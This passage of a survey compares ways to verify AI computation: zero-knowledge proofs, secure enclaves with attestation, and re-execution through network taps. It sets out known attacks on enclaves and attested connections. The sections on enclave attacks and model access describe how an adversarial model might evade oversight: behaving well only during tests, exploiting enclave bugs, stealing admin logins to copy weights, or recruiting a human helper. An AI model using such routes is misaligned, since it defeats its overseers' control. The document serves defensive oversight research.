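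Proof systems work with exact whole numbers, so designers generally replace the model with an integer version that fixes every rounding decision. Even then, a false calculation could satisfy the check if a total passed the prime used in the proof system, because it would start again from zero. Solberg's prime is only about 2³¹, and adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can give a total of about 2²⁹, so Solberg had to prove for every step that no total could pass the prime.

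The integer version also predicts text less well. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, ranks the same next token as most likely as the 16-bit original does at only 86.3 percent of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3 percent higher than the original's, compared with 0.7 percent higher for an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version. The loss on exam-style benchmarks is smaller, at most 1.7 points for two Qwen3 models. An overseer should still run safety tests on the integer version itself, because results for the original may not apply to it.

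Proofs also take a lot of computation and memory. The prover has to commit to the intermediate values of the calculation, which is about 600 billion numbers when Qwen2.5-32B processes 16,384 tokens. No ordinary machine can hold them all in memory, so Solberg's prover goes through the model layer by layer and recomputes values it would otherwise have to store. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares the times that designers of published systems report and finds that proving takes between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. For the two systems whose designers also report how long the model takes to run without a proof, the slowdown is between about 10 and 1,000 times.

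Lowering the precision of the weights has a limited effect on proving time. In the tests in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the length of the text had a much larger effect. Going from 4 to 32 tokens raised the proving time for two sizes of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by about 1.8 times.

### Evaluation proofs and the growth in model size

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of proofs of evaluation results for many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that requires no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The paper's software converts a model into a list of arithmetic steps and makes one key for proving and another for checking. It then runs the model on each test example and produces a proof that contains the output and a hash of the weights.

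The developer can publish these proofs as a bundle, and anyone can check them, compare the outputs with the right answers and calculate the score. For a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the bundle for the whole test set was less than 100 megabytes. A developer who doesn't want to release individual outputs can add another proof that reveals only the final score, but this requires more computation and gives outsiders more code to inspect. Both methods reveal the model's general design.

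Months later, a user who doubts that an answer came from the evaluated model can challenge the provider to prove it. The new proof must contain the same hash as the published evaluation. To keep this practical, South and colleagues use an approach they call "predict, then prove," in which the provider answers immediately and proves the answer later, perhaps only when someone asks. A valid proof verifies only that one answer, but if the challenges are random, a provider that often substitutes another model will probably get caught.

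The models in that work were tiny, with at most 250,000 parameters according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). Other groups were already working on language models, and the size they could handle grew quickly.

| System | Largest model reported | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | About an hour | Yes |
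| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |

These times come from different hardware and different amounts of text, so they are better evidence of the trend than of how the systems rank. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that a public version of zkLLM, rerun on a different card, took about 25.5 minutes, almost twice the published time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters.

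As of November 2026, Llama 4 Maverick is the largest model with a published proof of inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, the system behind the proof, as a way for providers to commit to a model and then prove that it produced each response. Only about 17 billion of Maverick's parameters are active for any one token, which keeps the work manageable. According to Pogorelec, the prover needs one H100 graphics processor and a machine with about 290 gigabytes of memory. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check.

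FlashProve still needs about 72 times as much processor time as fast, ordinary software running the same model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. It handles requests in batches of 24, so at the reported speed a customer would wait nearly four minutes for a batch. It also proves less than the headline figure suggests. Solberg notes that by default a proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

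Solberg built a competing system and has a stake in such comparisons, but the point matters for anyone who wants a whole transcript certified. Sable proves every token of a reply, as well as the random choices among tokens and the decision to stop. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, and Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proof for that request is large, at 134.8 mebibytes, and an auditor needs about 19 seconds on one processor core to check it. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, although zkLLM's published time comes from an older graphics processor.

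Provers can do less work by proving only part of a computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to the computation and then proves only a sample of the model's layers. It scales to a model with 70 billion parameters, but that result comes from a single run. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks one random path through the calculation. It takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit, while zkLLM takes over six minutes to prove. However, because the verifier checks only one path, it will usually miss a cheat that alters only a few values.

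Song objects to the integer models themselves. Commercial providers run floating-point models, and an honest provider can't produce a proof if its model's answer differs even slightly from the integer version's. Because these failures depend on the hidden calculation, they gradually leak information that the proof was supposed to hide. Song's design leaves the provider's software unchanged, records the calculation as it happens, and proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct to within the expected rounding error.

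This comes much closer to what customers receive, but at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song chose that setting because the common ways of saving money, such as sending the request to a cheaper model, make far more than half of the computation wrong. Reducing the share a provider could skip to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much proving work. The evidence so far comes from small tests, and the main timing, 450 seconds, is for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

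### Proofs of training

A proof of training would show that a developer produced the committed weights from stated data by a stated method. Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight, and the step that applies those adjustments.

VeriLoRA was the first system to do this for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it proves one step on a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. Proving a million such steps would take that processor almost eight years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Proving time rises about eightfold for a hundredfold increase in model size, but these times are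 only for a certificate of the forward pass.

Both systems are still a long way from a frontier training run, which may have millions of steps on thousands of processors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that nobody needs to prove all of them. Their proposal works like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
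2. During training, the processors hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step and link the hashes in a chain.
3. A device on the network cables independently hashes the data that passes between machines.
4. An auditor picks random steps. The developer reruns them from saved weights and proves, in zero knowledge, that the results fit the hashes and that a random sample of the operations is correct.

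The proof would cover the actual floating-point operations rather than an integer substitute. The researchers estimate an overhead of roughly 2 to 10 percent on a $100 million training run and think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. They estimate that specialised verification chips would take six to ten years.

Without the network device, all the evidence would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent record of a computation that never took place. Relying on the device also means that the scheme is not purely mathematical. In the stronger version, the auditor owns and installs the device, and in the weaker one, everyone has to trust a network card's signed software.

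### Is the cost still prohibitive?

In September 2026, Ansari was much less hopeful. Ansari's taxonomy puts zero-knowledge proofs of inference in a category it describes as roughly five to ten years from use, because proving costs are "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability" for frontier models.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Ansari is writing about a proof for every output of a commercial model, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are writing about occasional proofs of a training run. Their estimate of 2 to 10 percent also covers only the slowdown in training, not the work of producing the proofs.

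Ansari's rating predates FlashProve and Sable, and part of it is now out of date. Ansari wrote that research demonstrations existed for small models, and two months later FlashProve handled a model with 400 billion parameters. Ansari's assessment of the computing overhead still holds if every reply needs a proof, since few providers would accept a 72-fold increase in processor time. But if a provider had to prove only one randomly chosen reply in a thousand, the overhead would average about 7 percent.

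Whether that is enough depends on how often the provider cheats. If it substitutes a cheaper model for 1 percent of its replies, 500 random audits have less than a 1 percent chance of missing every substitution. If it falsifies one reply in 10,000, perhaps only replies to a particular customer, the same audits have about a 95 percent chance of missing the fraud. For audits to work, the provider also must not know in advance which replies the auditor will pick.

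The case for low-overhead proofs of training is weaker, because nobody has built the system. The largest part of the estimated overhead comes from making training exactly repeatable. The researchers give a range of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight processors, then apply it to a model with 405 billion. Large runs often split single layers across several processors, and the existing software for doing this repeatably loses 64 to 89 percent of its communication speed, which the researchers propose to fix with new software. The hashing estimate of 0.5 to 1.5 percent also assumes an optimised program, while the current one takes 1.6 to 3.3 percent. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as Maverick, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The researchers say both are increasingly important at the frontier.

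A full trial would settle most of this. It would train the same large model twice on a cluster of realistic size, once with verification and once without, and report the slowdown and the cost of proving enough steps. An auditor needs about 300 random challenges to have a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one false step when 1 percent of steps are false, and more if the sampling inside each step can miss the error. If the slowdown and the proofs together added less than 10 percent to the cost of the run, the optimists would be right. If the proofs alone cost as much as the training, Ansari's kind of pessimism would apply to training as well. For inference, the equivalent measurement is the cost of proving complete replies from a commercial model under normal load, with long prompts and random sampling.

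### What a proof leaves out

A valid proof covers one precisely worded statement, and readers can easily think it proves more. Song's proof shows that the provider possesses a computation that fits the reply. It doesn't show which machine did the work, or that the results a model received from outside tools were true. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a truncated reply passes as a shorter reply. A proof of an evaluation score doesn't show that the test was good, and the weights behind a valid proof may contain a backdoor. The same limits apply to a proof that a reward model computed a given score.

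The verifier also depends on software. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that their protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. But according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match, and the prover has had only ordinary testing.

Proofs hold up well against an outside attacker. Someone who alters replies on the way to the customer can't supply matching proofs, and even a thief with a copy of the weights can prove only what the committed model computes. An attacker could still block the proofs. They could also trick a customer into using the wrong commitment, so customers need a reliable source for the correct one, such as a transparency log.

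A proof prevents a dishonest operator from passing off a cheaper model's answer as the committed model's, which a sealed log cannot do. The operator still chooses which model to commit to, and it can use another model for any request that nobody will ask it to prove. It may also refuse to prove an embarrassing answer, so an overseer has to treat a missing proof as a failure. If the model picks tokens at random, the operator could try many random seeds and keep the reply it likes best. Solberg's system prevents this by deriving the seed from a number the customer supplies, while Song's explicitly excludes seed manipulation from its guarantee.

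If an adversarial model gained access to the servers and changed its own weights, its replies would no longer match the commitment, and a verifier it couldn't control would notice. A proof doesn't protect against a model that deceives people with its original weights. If such a model recognises a safety test and behaves well until the test is over, the proof the overseer receives will still be valid.

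## The case for secure hardware, and the attacks on it

Secure hardware avoids most of the work and delay of mathematical proofs. An enclave runs a model's ordinary software, so nobody has to convert the model to whole numbers or wait for a proof. But the verifier has to trust the chip and the company that made it.

Cloud customers already use enclaves to keep data from the companies whose machines they rent. The cloud provider runs the chip, its manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, applies enclaves to AI models. A developer could put its model on another company's machines without letting that company read the weights, and customers could send prompts that neither company can read. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth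 and colleagues at Cambridge, proposes running safety tests on the same kind of hardware.

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already offer private AI services built this way, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026). A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave. Gloria Z sees the commercial demand for these services as a major advantage for oversight, because companies that sell provable privacy must solve many of an auditor's problems anyway. An auditor could run the same check as a customer's app and, if the approved software includes safety filters and a log, confirm that they are in place without reading anyone's conversations.

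### What an enclave protects

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory of every program, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one server into several virtual machines. An enclave blocks this access. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that no software can read, and disables the debugging features that would let an outsider watch the program run. The hypervisor still decides which memory the enclave gets, but it can read only encrypted data there.

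Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX protected a single program, had little memory, and needed specially written software. Newer designs, including AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Such a *confidential virtual machine* can run existing software largely unchanged and has enough memory for a language model.

### Attestation step by step

A customer or auditor can't see what a remote server is running. Attestation provides evidence of what is running in five steps.

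1. The machine performs a *measured boot*. As it starts up, each piece of software hashes the next piece before handing over control, and the chip adds the hash to a special register. If the register holds m and the next component is c, the new value is m′ = H(m ∥ H(c)). This is the hash chain of a sealed log, applied to software. Programs can add to the register but can't set it to a value of their choice, so the final value depends on every component and on their order.
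2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and asks the chip for a report. The report contains the register values, the version of the chip's firmware (its built-in software), the enclave's new public key, and a random number that the verifier has just sent. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
3. The chip signs the report with an attestation key. A secret key that the manufacturer fused into the chip certifies the attestation key.
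4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's own. Without that chain, the verifier would know only that some key had signed the report. The verifier also rejects outdated firmware and compares the measurement with the expected value.
5. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts a secret with the enclave's public key and sends it over. For an AI developer, that secret is the key that decrypts the model's weights.

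The fourth step works only if the verifier knows which measurement to expect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend sharing the enclave's source code with everyone who relies on it and making the build reproducible, so that each party can compile the code and get an identical file. Otherwise, the party that builds the enclave could add a hidden leak, and the chip's accurate measurement of the altered program would not reveal it.

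Updates make the comparison harder. Any change to a component produces a completely different measurement, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*. A group of servers running three firmware versions, two boot programs and four operating system versions could have 24 legitimate combinations. An overseer without an up-to-date list of correct values can't tell an attack from routine maintenance.

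The measurement can also be incomplete. A setting that the chip doesn't measure can change what an approved program does, and the attestation will still look valid. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits identified incomplete measurement as a major source of weaknesses when it audited WhatsApp's system.

### Releasing the key to the weights

Because the weights stay encrypted until the last step, a machine running the wrong software can't use them. The service that releases the key is therefore as important as the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put this service.

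The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient because it often has built-in support for checking enclaves. But an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the access rule and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. The provider could also bypass the rule.

The developer can instead run the service on its own machine. The developer must then write the code that checks attestations, and a mistake in that code could release the key to a fake enclave.

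The third option is to create the key inside the enclave and never let it leave. The RAND Corporation's security levels for model weights effectively require this for models that need protection from the most capable attackers, including states. This design is difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage for the key.

Developers also have to revoke approval for old enclave versions. Otherwise, an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw, let it pass attestation, and exploit the flaw once the enclave receives the key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

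### Graphics processors

Large models need graphics processors, whose memory lies outside the main processor's protection. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode with its own attestation and sets up an encrypted link with the main processor. A customer can receive the attestations for both processors together.

A provider can also reserve an ordinary graphics processor for the enclave's use, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure because data travels unencrypted between the graphics processor and the main processor. Chutes, which sells private inference, says that some services produce a valid attestation for the main processor while leaving the graphics processor unprotected. Whoever controls the host can then read the weights and the customer's data. A buyer should therefore check that the attestation covers both chips.

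Scale is another limit. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential computing didn't support several graphics processors working together, which the largest models need. Pattern Labs and Anthropic excluded the links between processors from their analysis. In June 2026, Gloria Z still described frontier models as too large for a single enclave and said researchers had yet to test enclave-based verification on them.

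### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues designed a safety test in which the developer sends its model's weights, and the auditor sends its questions, to an enclave that neither controls. Neither party sees what the other sent.

Before the test, the enclave attests to its software and supplies a public key. The developer encrypts the model with that key, and the auditor encrypts the test questions and the program that scores the answers. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test in a sandbox (a restricted area that keeps the code from interfering with the rest of the enclave), and releases only the overall score. It also publishes, in a transparency log, an attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model and the test.

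When an enclave later loads the model to serve customers, it checks the model's hash against the one in the published audit and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its audit score. This lets customers verify that the model they are using is the one the auditor tested.

The researchers built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, and ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The enclave had no graphics processor and limited memory, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions (MMLU), summaries, and conversations that might draw out toxic replies (ToxicChat). For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and a 16-bit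 version on an Nvidia L40S graphics processor.

| | Enclave | No enclave | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, a 200-token reply takes almost two minutes in the enclave and one second on the graphics processor. Each token costs about 48 times as much in the enclave. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is for the ordinary processor without an enclave.

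Most of the slowdown comes from running without a graphics processor. With the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by about 10 percent, though it more than doubled the price because it needed a larger rented machine. That 10 percent figure is the best evidence here that enclaves run at close to normal speed, and it is far smaller than the overhead of FlashProve's proofs.

The enclave didn't cause the lower accuracy either. The compressed model scored about as low without the enclave, and a difference of 1.2 points on 500 questions is well within chance. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to compression and a shorter context, which limited how much text the model could take in at once.

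They expect a version on graphics processors with confidential computing to cost as little as five times the normal price, but they didn't build one. Google DeepMind applied the idea to a commercial model in its trial of confidential benchmarks.

Compression also weakens one part of the design. The enclave can certify that it made the small model from the full one, and the researchers suggest that a developer could then serve the full model based on the small one's audit. But the certificate doesn't show that the two models behave alike. Their accuracy differs by 7.5 points in the researchers' own figures, and a safety test could show a similar gap.

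The prototype also requires some of the trust that enclaves are supposed to remove, because Amazon both runs the machines and, as the hardware vendor, signs the attestations. This may suit an auditor and a developer who trust Amazon but not each other, though it would not suit an investigation of Amazon itself.

### Attacks by someone who has the machine

Data travels between the processor and the memory chips, and someone with physical access to the server can attach a device to that connection. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. In 2025, the WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and the Battering RAM team, from KU Leuven and Birmingham, used devices costing between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). Both teams defeated the secrecy and the attestation of enclaves on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

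Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, extended this to DDR5, the memory used in newer servers, for under $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign a report that any software they chose was running inside an enclave when it wasn't. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor, despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier attacks.

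The attack affected Nvidia's graphics processors indirectly. The team took a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer and presented it as its own. Nvidia's system uses the confidential virtual machine as its anchor of trust, the researchers told SecurityWeek, so breaking the main processor's attestation undermined the graphics processor's too. The team then ran an interface to a language model with no enclave protection and still passed the checks. An auditor relying on those checks could have accepted results from any model the operator chose.

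These attacks work because server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted the weakness in the server version in order to protect 1 terabyte, which made room for AI models.

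Intel's statement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks like this one are outside the scope of its products' protections, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption on existing chips with an update, so they expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

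Some services have therefore started verifying that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, and others plan to accept only particular processors from a list. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove which organisation holds the machine, on the assumption that a trustworthy organisation will keep physical attackers out.

That assumption may be reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, but it doesn't help an overseer who suspects the organisation that holds the machine. If an AI company runs its own data centre, proof that the server belongs to the company only confirms that the company has physical access to it. The overseer would need inspectors, tamper-resistant seals or a host that both sides trust.

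### Attacks on the connection

A client can check a genuine attestation from one machine and then unknowingly send its data to another. Many services try to prevent this with *attested TLS*, which adds an attestation to TLS, the standard method for encrypting web traffic. The enclave includes information about the connection in its signed report, so the report should be useless on any other connection.

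Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied seven ways of doing this during the handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on their keys. They used ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for possible attacks. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none of the seven prevented relay attacks, in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. Such an attack could expose an auditor's confidential test questions or let the attacker change the answers the auditor receives.

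Some of the methods are weaker than others. The weakest include only a random number from the client, which an attacker can pass on to a real enclave. Sardar and colleagues say Meta's AI system uses this method. Others include the server's public key, so the attacker must first obtain the matching private key. Contrast (a product of Edgeless Systems) and Cocos AI (a confidential computing system for AI) combine the key with a random number, and the researchers found both vulnerable.

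The flaw's official entry, CVE-2026-33697, concerns Cocos AI. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists three possible routes to the private key: physical access, side channels (clues such as timing or power use), and attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity, while the other rated enclave flaws on the researchers' list score between 2.5 and 5.9. TEE.fail, which arguably did more damage, has no entry in the public register.

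No patch existed when NIST published the entry in March 2026. By April, the entry listed versions before 0.9.0 as affected, according to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026).

Sardar and colleagues favour sending the attestation after the handshake, because during the handshake the client hasn't yet authenticated the server. Van Lare (2026) wrote *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* for Anjuna, a company that sells confidential computing. He accepts the finding but says it affects one way of linking attestation to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. He prefers a design in which the enclave must pass attestation before it receives its secrets.

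*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that attests that the server's one-time key for a connection came from inside the protected machine. The tool holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds and requires no changes to the application. *TEE Anchor* argues that proof of ownership would help here too, by ruling out machines where an attacker could get physical access. That works only if physical access is the attacker's only route to the key, but NIST lists two others.

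These repairs seem feasible because they change software and protocols. The relay weakness is therefore easier to deal with than TEE.fail, where the problem is in chips data centres have already installed.

### Does a model's lack of physical access protect the enclave?

TEE.fail requires someone to attach a device to the server, which an AI model can't do. The attack is therefore less relevant if the worry is an adversarial model in a company's own data centre. The company controls access to the building and wants its enclaves to work, so it has no reason to attack its own hardware.

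But once somebody has extracted an attestation key through a physical attack, anyone with a copy, including a model, can use another computer to sign false reports without further physical access, until verifiers learn of the theft and stop accepting the key. A model might also persuade or pay a person to carry out the physical attack.

Other attacks need only software. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw in how some AMD processors direct data to memory. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious host can use it to gain full access to the memory of confidential virtual machines and to forge attestation reports, and that the attack worked every time in the researchers' tests. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. AMD treated this flaw as within scope and has released or scheduled firmware fixes.

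Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, found another way to attack AMD chips. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) explains that an attacker with privileged control of the host could run malicious code inside a confidential virtual machine. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the protection fails if simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two streams of instructions, is switched on.

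A dishonest operator has administrator rights from the start. A model would have to break into the host or already have those rights, perhaps because the company uses it to manage servers. Engineers can do a lot to prevent this by giving the model fewer permissions and installing firmware updates promptly.

The model may also run inside the enclave, which is designed to protect its contents from the host but not to protect the host or the log from the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bugs in how the enclave handles incoming data could let an attacker run code inside it. They also list flaws in the operating system and common AI libraries, and unnecessary network connections. If the model is adversarial, these weaknesses matter more than TEE.fail, because the model's outputs and the results of its tool calls may pass through that software.

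Attestation may not reveal such a takeover. The chip measures software when it loads, so if a model later exploits a bug and changes the running program, a new report can still contain the original, approved measurement. Gloria Z makes the same general point about software that changes after start-up. The remedies are ordinary security engineering. Developers can leave out every component the model doesn't need, including the command line, and confine the model to a sandbox, as Schnabl and colleagues do. Developers can also have an outside party keep the log, so that control of the enclave isn't enough to rewrite the log.

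Debug mode is another weak point because it lets outsiders watch or change what an enclave is doing. If the key service releases the weights to an enclave in this mode, anyone who can start one may be able to copy the weights. Anyone who can edit the key service's access rules may also be able to copy them. A model that stole an administrator's login could use either route without defeating the chip's protections.

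| Weakness | What an attacker needs | Dishonest operator | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail | Physical access and cheap equipment | Has the access | Needs a human helper or a key that someone else extracted |
| Fabricked, StackWarp | Administrator control of the host | Has the control | Must gain it |
| Relay in attested connections | A position on the network, and in some designs a stolen key | Has the position and may be able to get the key | Must gain whatever the design requires |
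| Bugs in the enclave's software | A way to send it harmful data | Can send data from the host | May be able to act from inside |
| Loose rules for releasing keys | An account that can change them | Has it if the operator runs the key service | Must steal or receive access |

### Can anyone audit the chip?

Even if engineers fixed every known flaw, the verifier would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. In a post written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Gloria Z argues that the biggest problem is "hardware auditability". Outsiders can inspect an enclave's source code and build it themselves, but they can't do the same with a processor, because its design and much of its manufacture are secret. If an inspector visited the factory, everyone else would have to trust the inspector.

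The hardest problem is control of the keys. AMD, Intel and Nvidia each control the certificates for their own chips. Anyone able to use a manufacturer's certifying key could, in principle, produce a valid attestation for software that had never run, without owning a chip. The manufacturer might do this itself or under pressure from its government. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable for an international agreement on AI.

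Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several companies' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. An operator would then have to defeat every system to deceive everybody. But every enclave would have to hold the model and test questions, and a single compromised enclave could leak them. The suggestion is therefore more useful for open-weight models and public tests than for secret ones.

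Gloria Z is more hopeful about physical and side-channel attacks, and expects years of testing and repair to reduce them. TEE.fail suggests that some of these repairs will require new chips. To address the auditing problem, Gloria Z points to open designs such as OpenTitan, some of which are already in commercial products. Outsiders can examine these designs for mistakes or back doors, though they would still need evidence that the factory made the chip as designed. One way to reduce dependence on the manufacturer's keys is to derive each chip's identity from tiny physical differences between chips.

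Unmitigated Risk, whose author also supports confidential computing, puts more weight on practical failures, including a growing record of flaws and an attestation system that "does not work at scale". An open chip design won't help overseers much if they can't keep track of which measurements are correct.

Which obstacle matters more depends on the adversary. A company that wants to contain its own model can usually trust what Intel or AMD says about a chip, because the model had no part in making it. For that company, incomplete measurements and late updates are more likely causes of failure. Two states that suspect each other must first settle whether they can trust the manufacturer.

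Inspectors would also need to know what the rest of the hardware is doing. An attestation covers one virtual machine, and the same server could run a second one with a different model and no safety filters. Gloria Z calculates that a data centre with 10,000 graphics processors could use 1 percent of its capacity to perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit in the institute's proposed treaty. To catch this, inspectors would have to compare the attestations with outside evidence, such as electricity use and network traffic, and rerun randomly chosen computations.

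## The case for re-execution without trusted chips

Some researchers would leave out the attestations and rely entirely on outside evidence and rerun computations. They expect that rival states, and perhaps rival companies, will never agree on a chip both can trust. A saboteur in a chip factory can plant a flaw by changing only the trace chemicals in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) cites this attack and adds that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

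These researchers also doubt that general proofs are fast enough. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimated that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. FlashProve has since brought the figure down to about 72 times for one large model, but Cankaya still treats proofs as a fallback until they mature.

Re-execution is simpler in principle, since the verifier just runs the model again. The hard parts are getting a trustworthy record of what the original machine did and rerunning the computation without exposing the operator's secrets.

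*If you can't trust then verify* argues that powerful adversaries can still make a deal, as the United States did with Russia over nuclear weapons, if the design assumes distrust at every level. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Nobody has yet built a complete system.

### From network tap to verdict

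Cankaya's design is the most detailed so far. The prover is a state together with its AI companies, and the verifier is a rival state. A single request to a model would go through these steps:

1. The request and the reply pass through a cable fitted with a *network tap*, a device that copies traffic. The tap hashes the traffic, signs the hashes and sends only these to the verifier.
2. The hashes leave on an optical fibre, and a splitter gives the prover an identical signal. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
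3. The prover keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which jobs.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover takes the matching plaintext into an isolated room in its own facility, along with details of the hardware and software that did the work.
5. At least three computers in the room check the plaintext against the hashes, rerun the computation and check whether it followed the rules. The prover trusts one computer, the verifier another and a third party the third.
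6. The computers compare verdicts, and only an answer on which they agree leaves the room. If nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes they checked.

If the prover can't produce matching plaintext, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the parties investigate. They also investigate if the computers give different answers, and in that case no answer leaves the room. A compromised computer could still leak one bit by causing a failure, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

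This design has no processor that both sides must trust. The shared parts are simple optical components. The splitter, for example, can be just fused strands of glass, which either side can inspect under a microscope.

A trusted computer may be too simple to run a large model, so it can pass the work to a fast, untrusted AI chip. The computer gives the chip the inputs but not the output that the prover reported, so a sabotaged chip can't simply return that output and has to do the computation.

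### Why the taps do so little

Cankaya separates capturing the evidence from evaluating it because the two jobs need opposite kinds of machine. The taps run continuously inside the prover's data centre and capture everything, so they should have fixed circuits and no software, which gives an attacker very little to exploit.

Evaluation needs powerful, programmable computers because it involves reassembling files, running models and judging whether a use was forbidden. These computers are easier to attack, but they handle only a small sample and can work slowly, with no connection to other networks. The parties can also recheck old records with better software, so cheating has to escape detection by future inspection programs as well as present ones.

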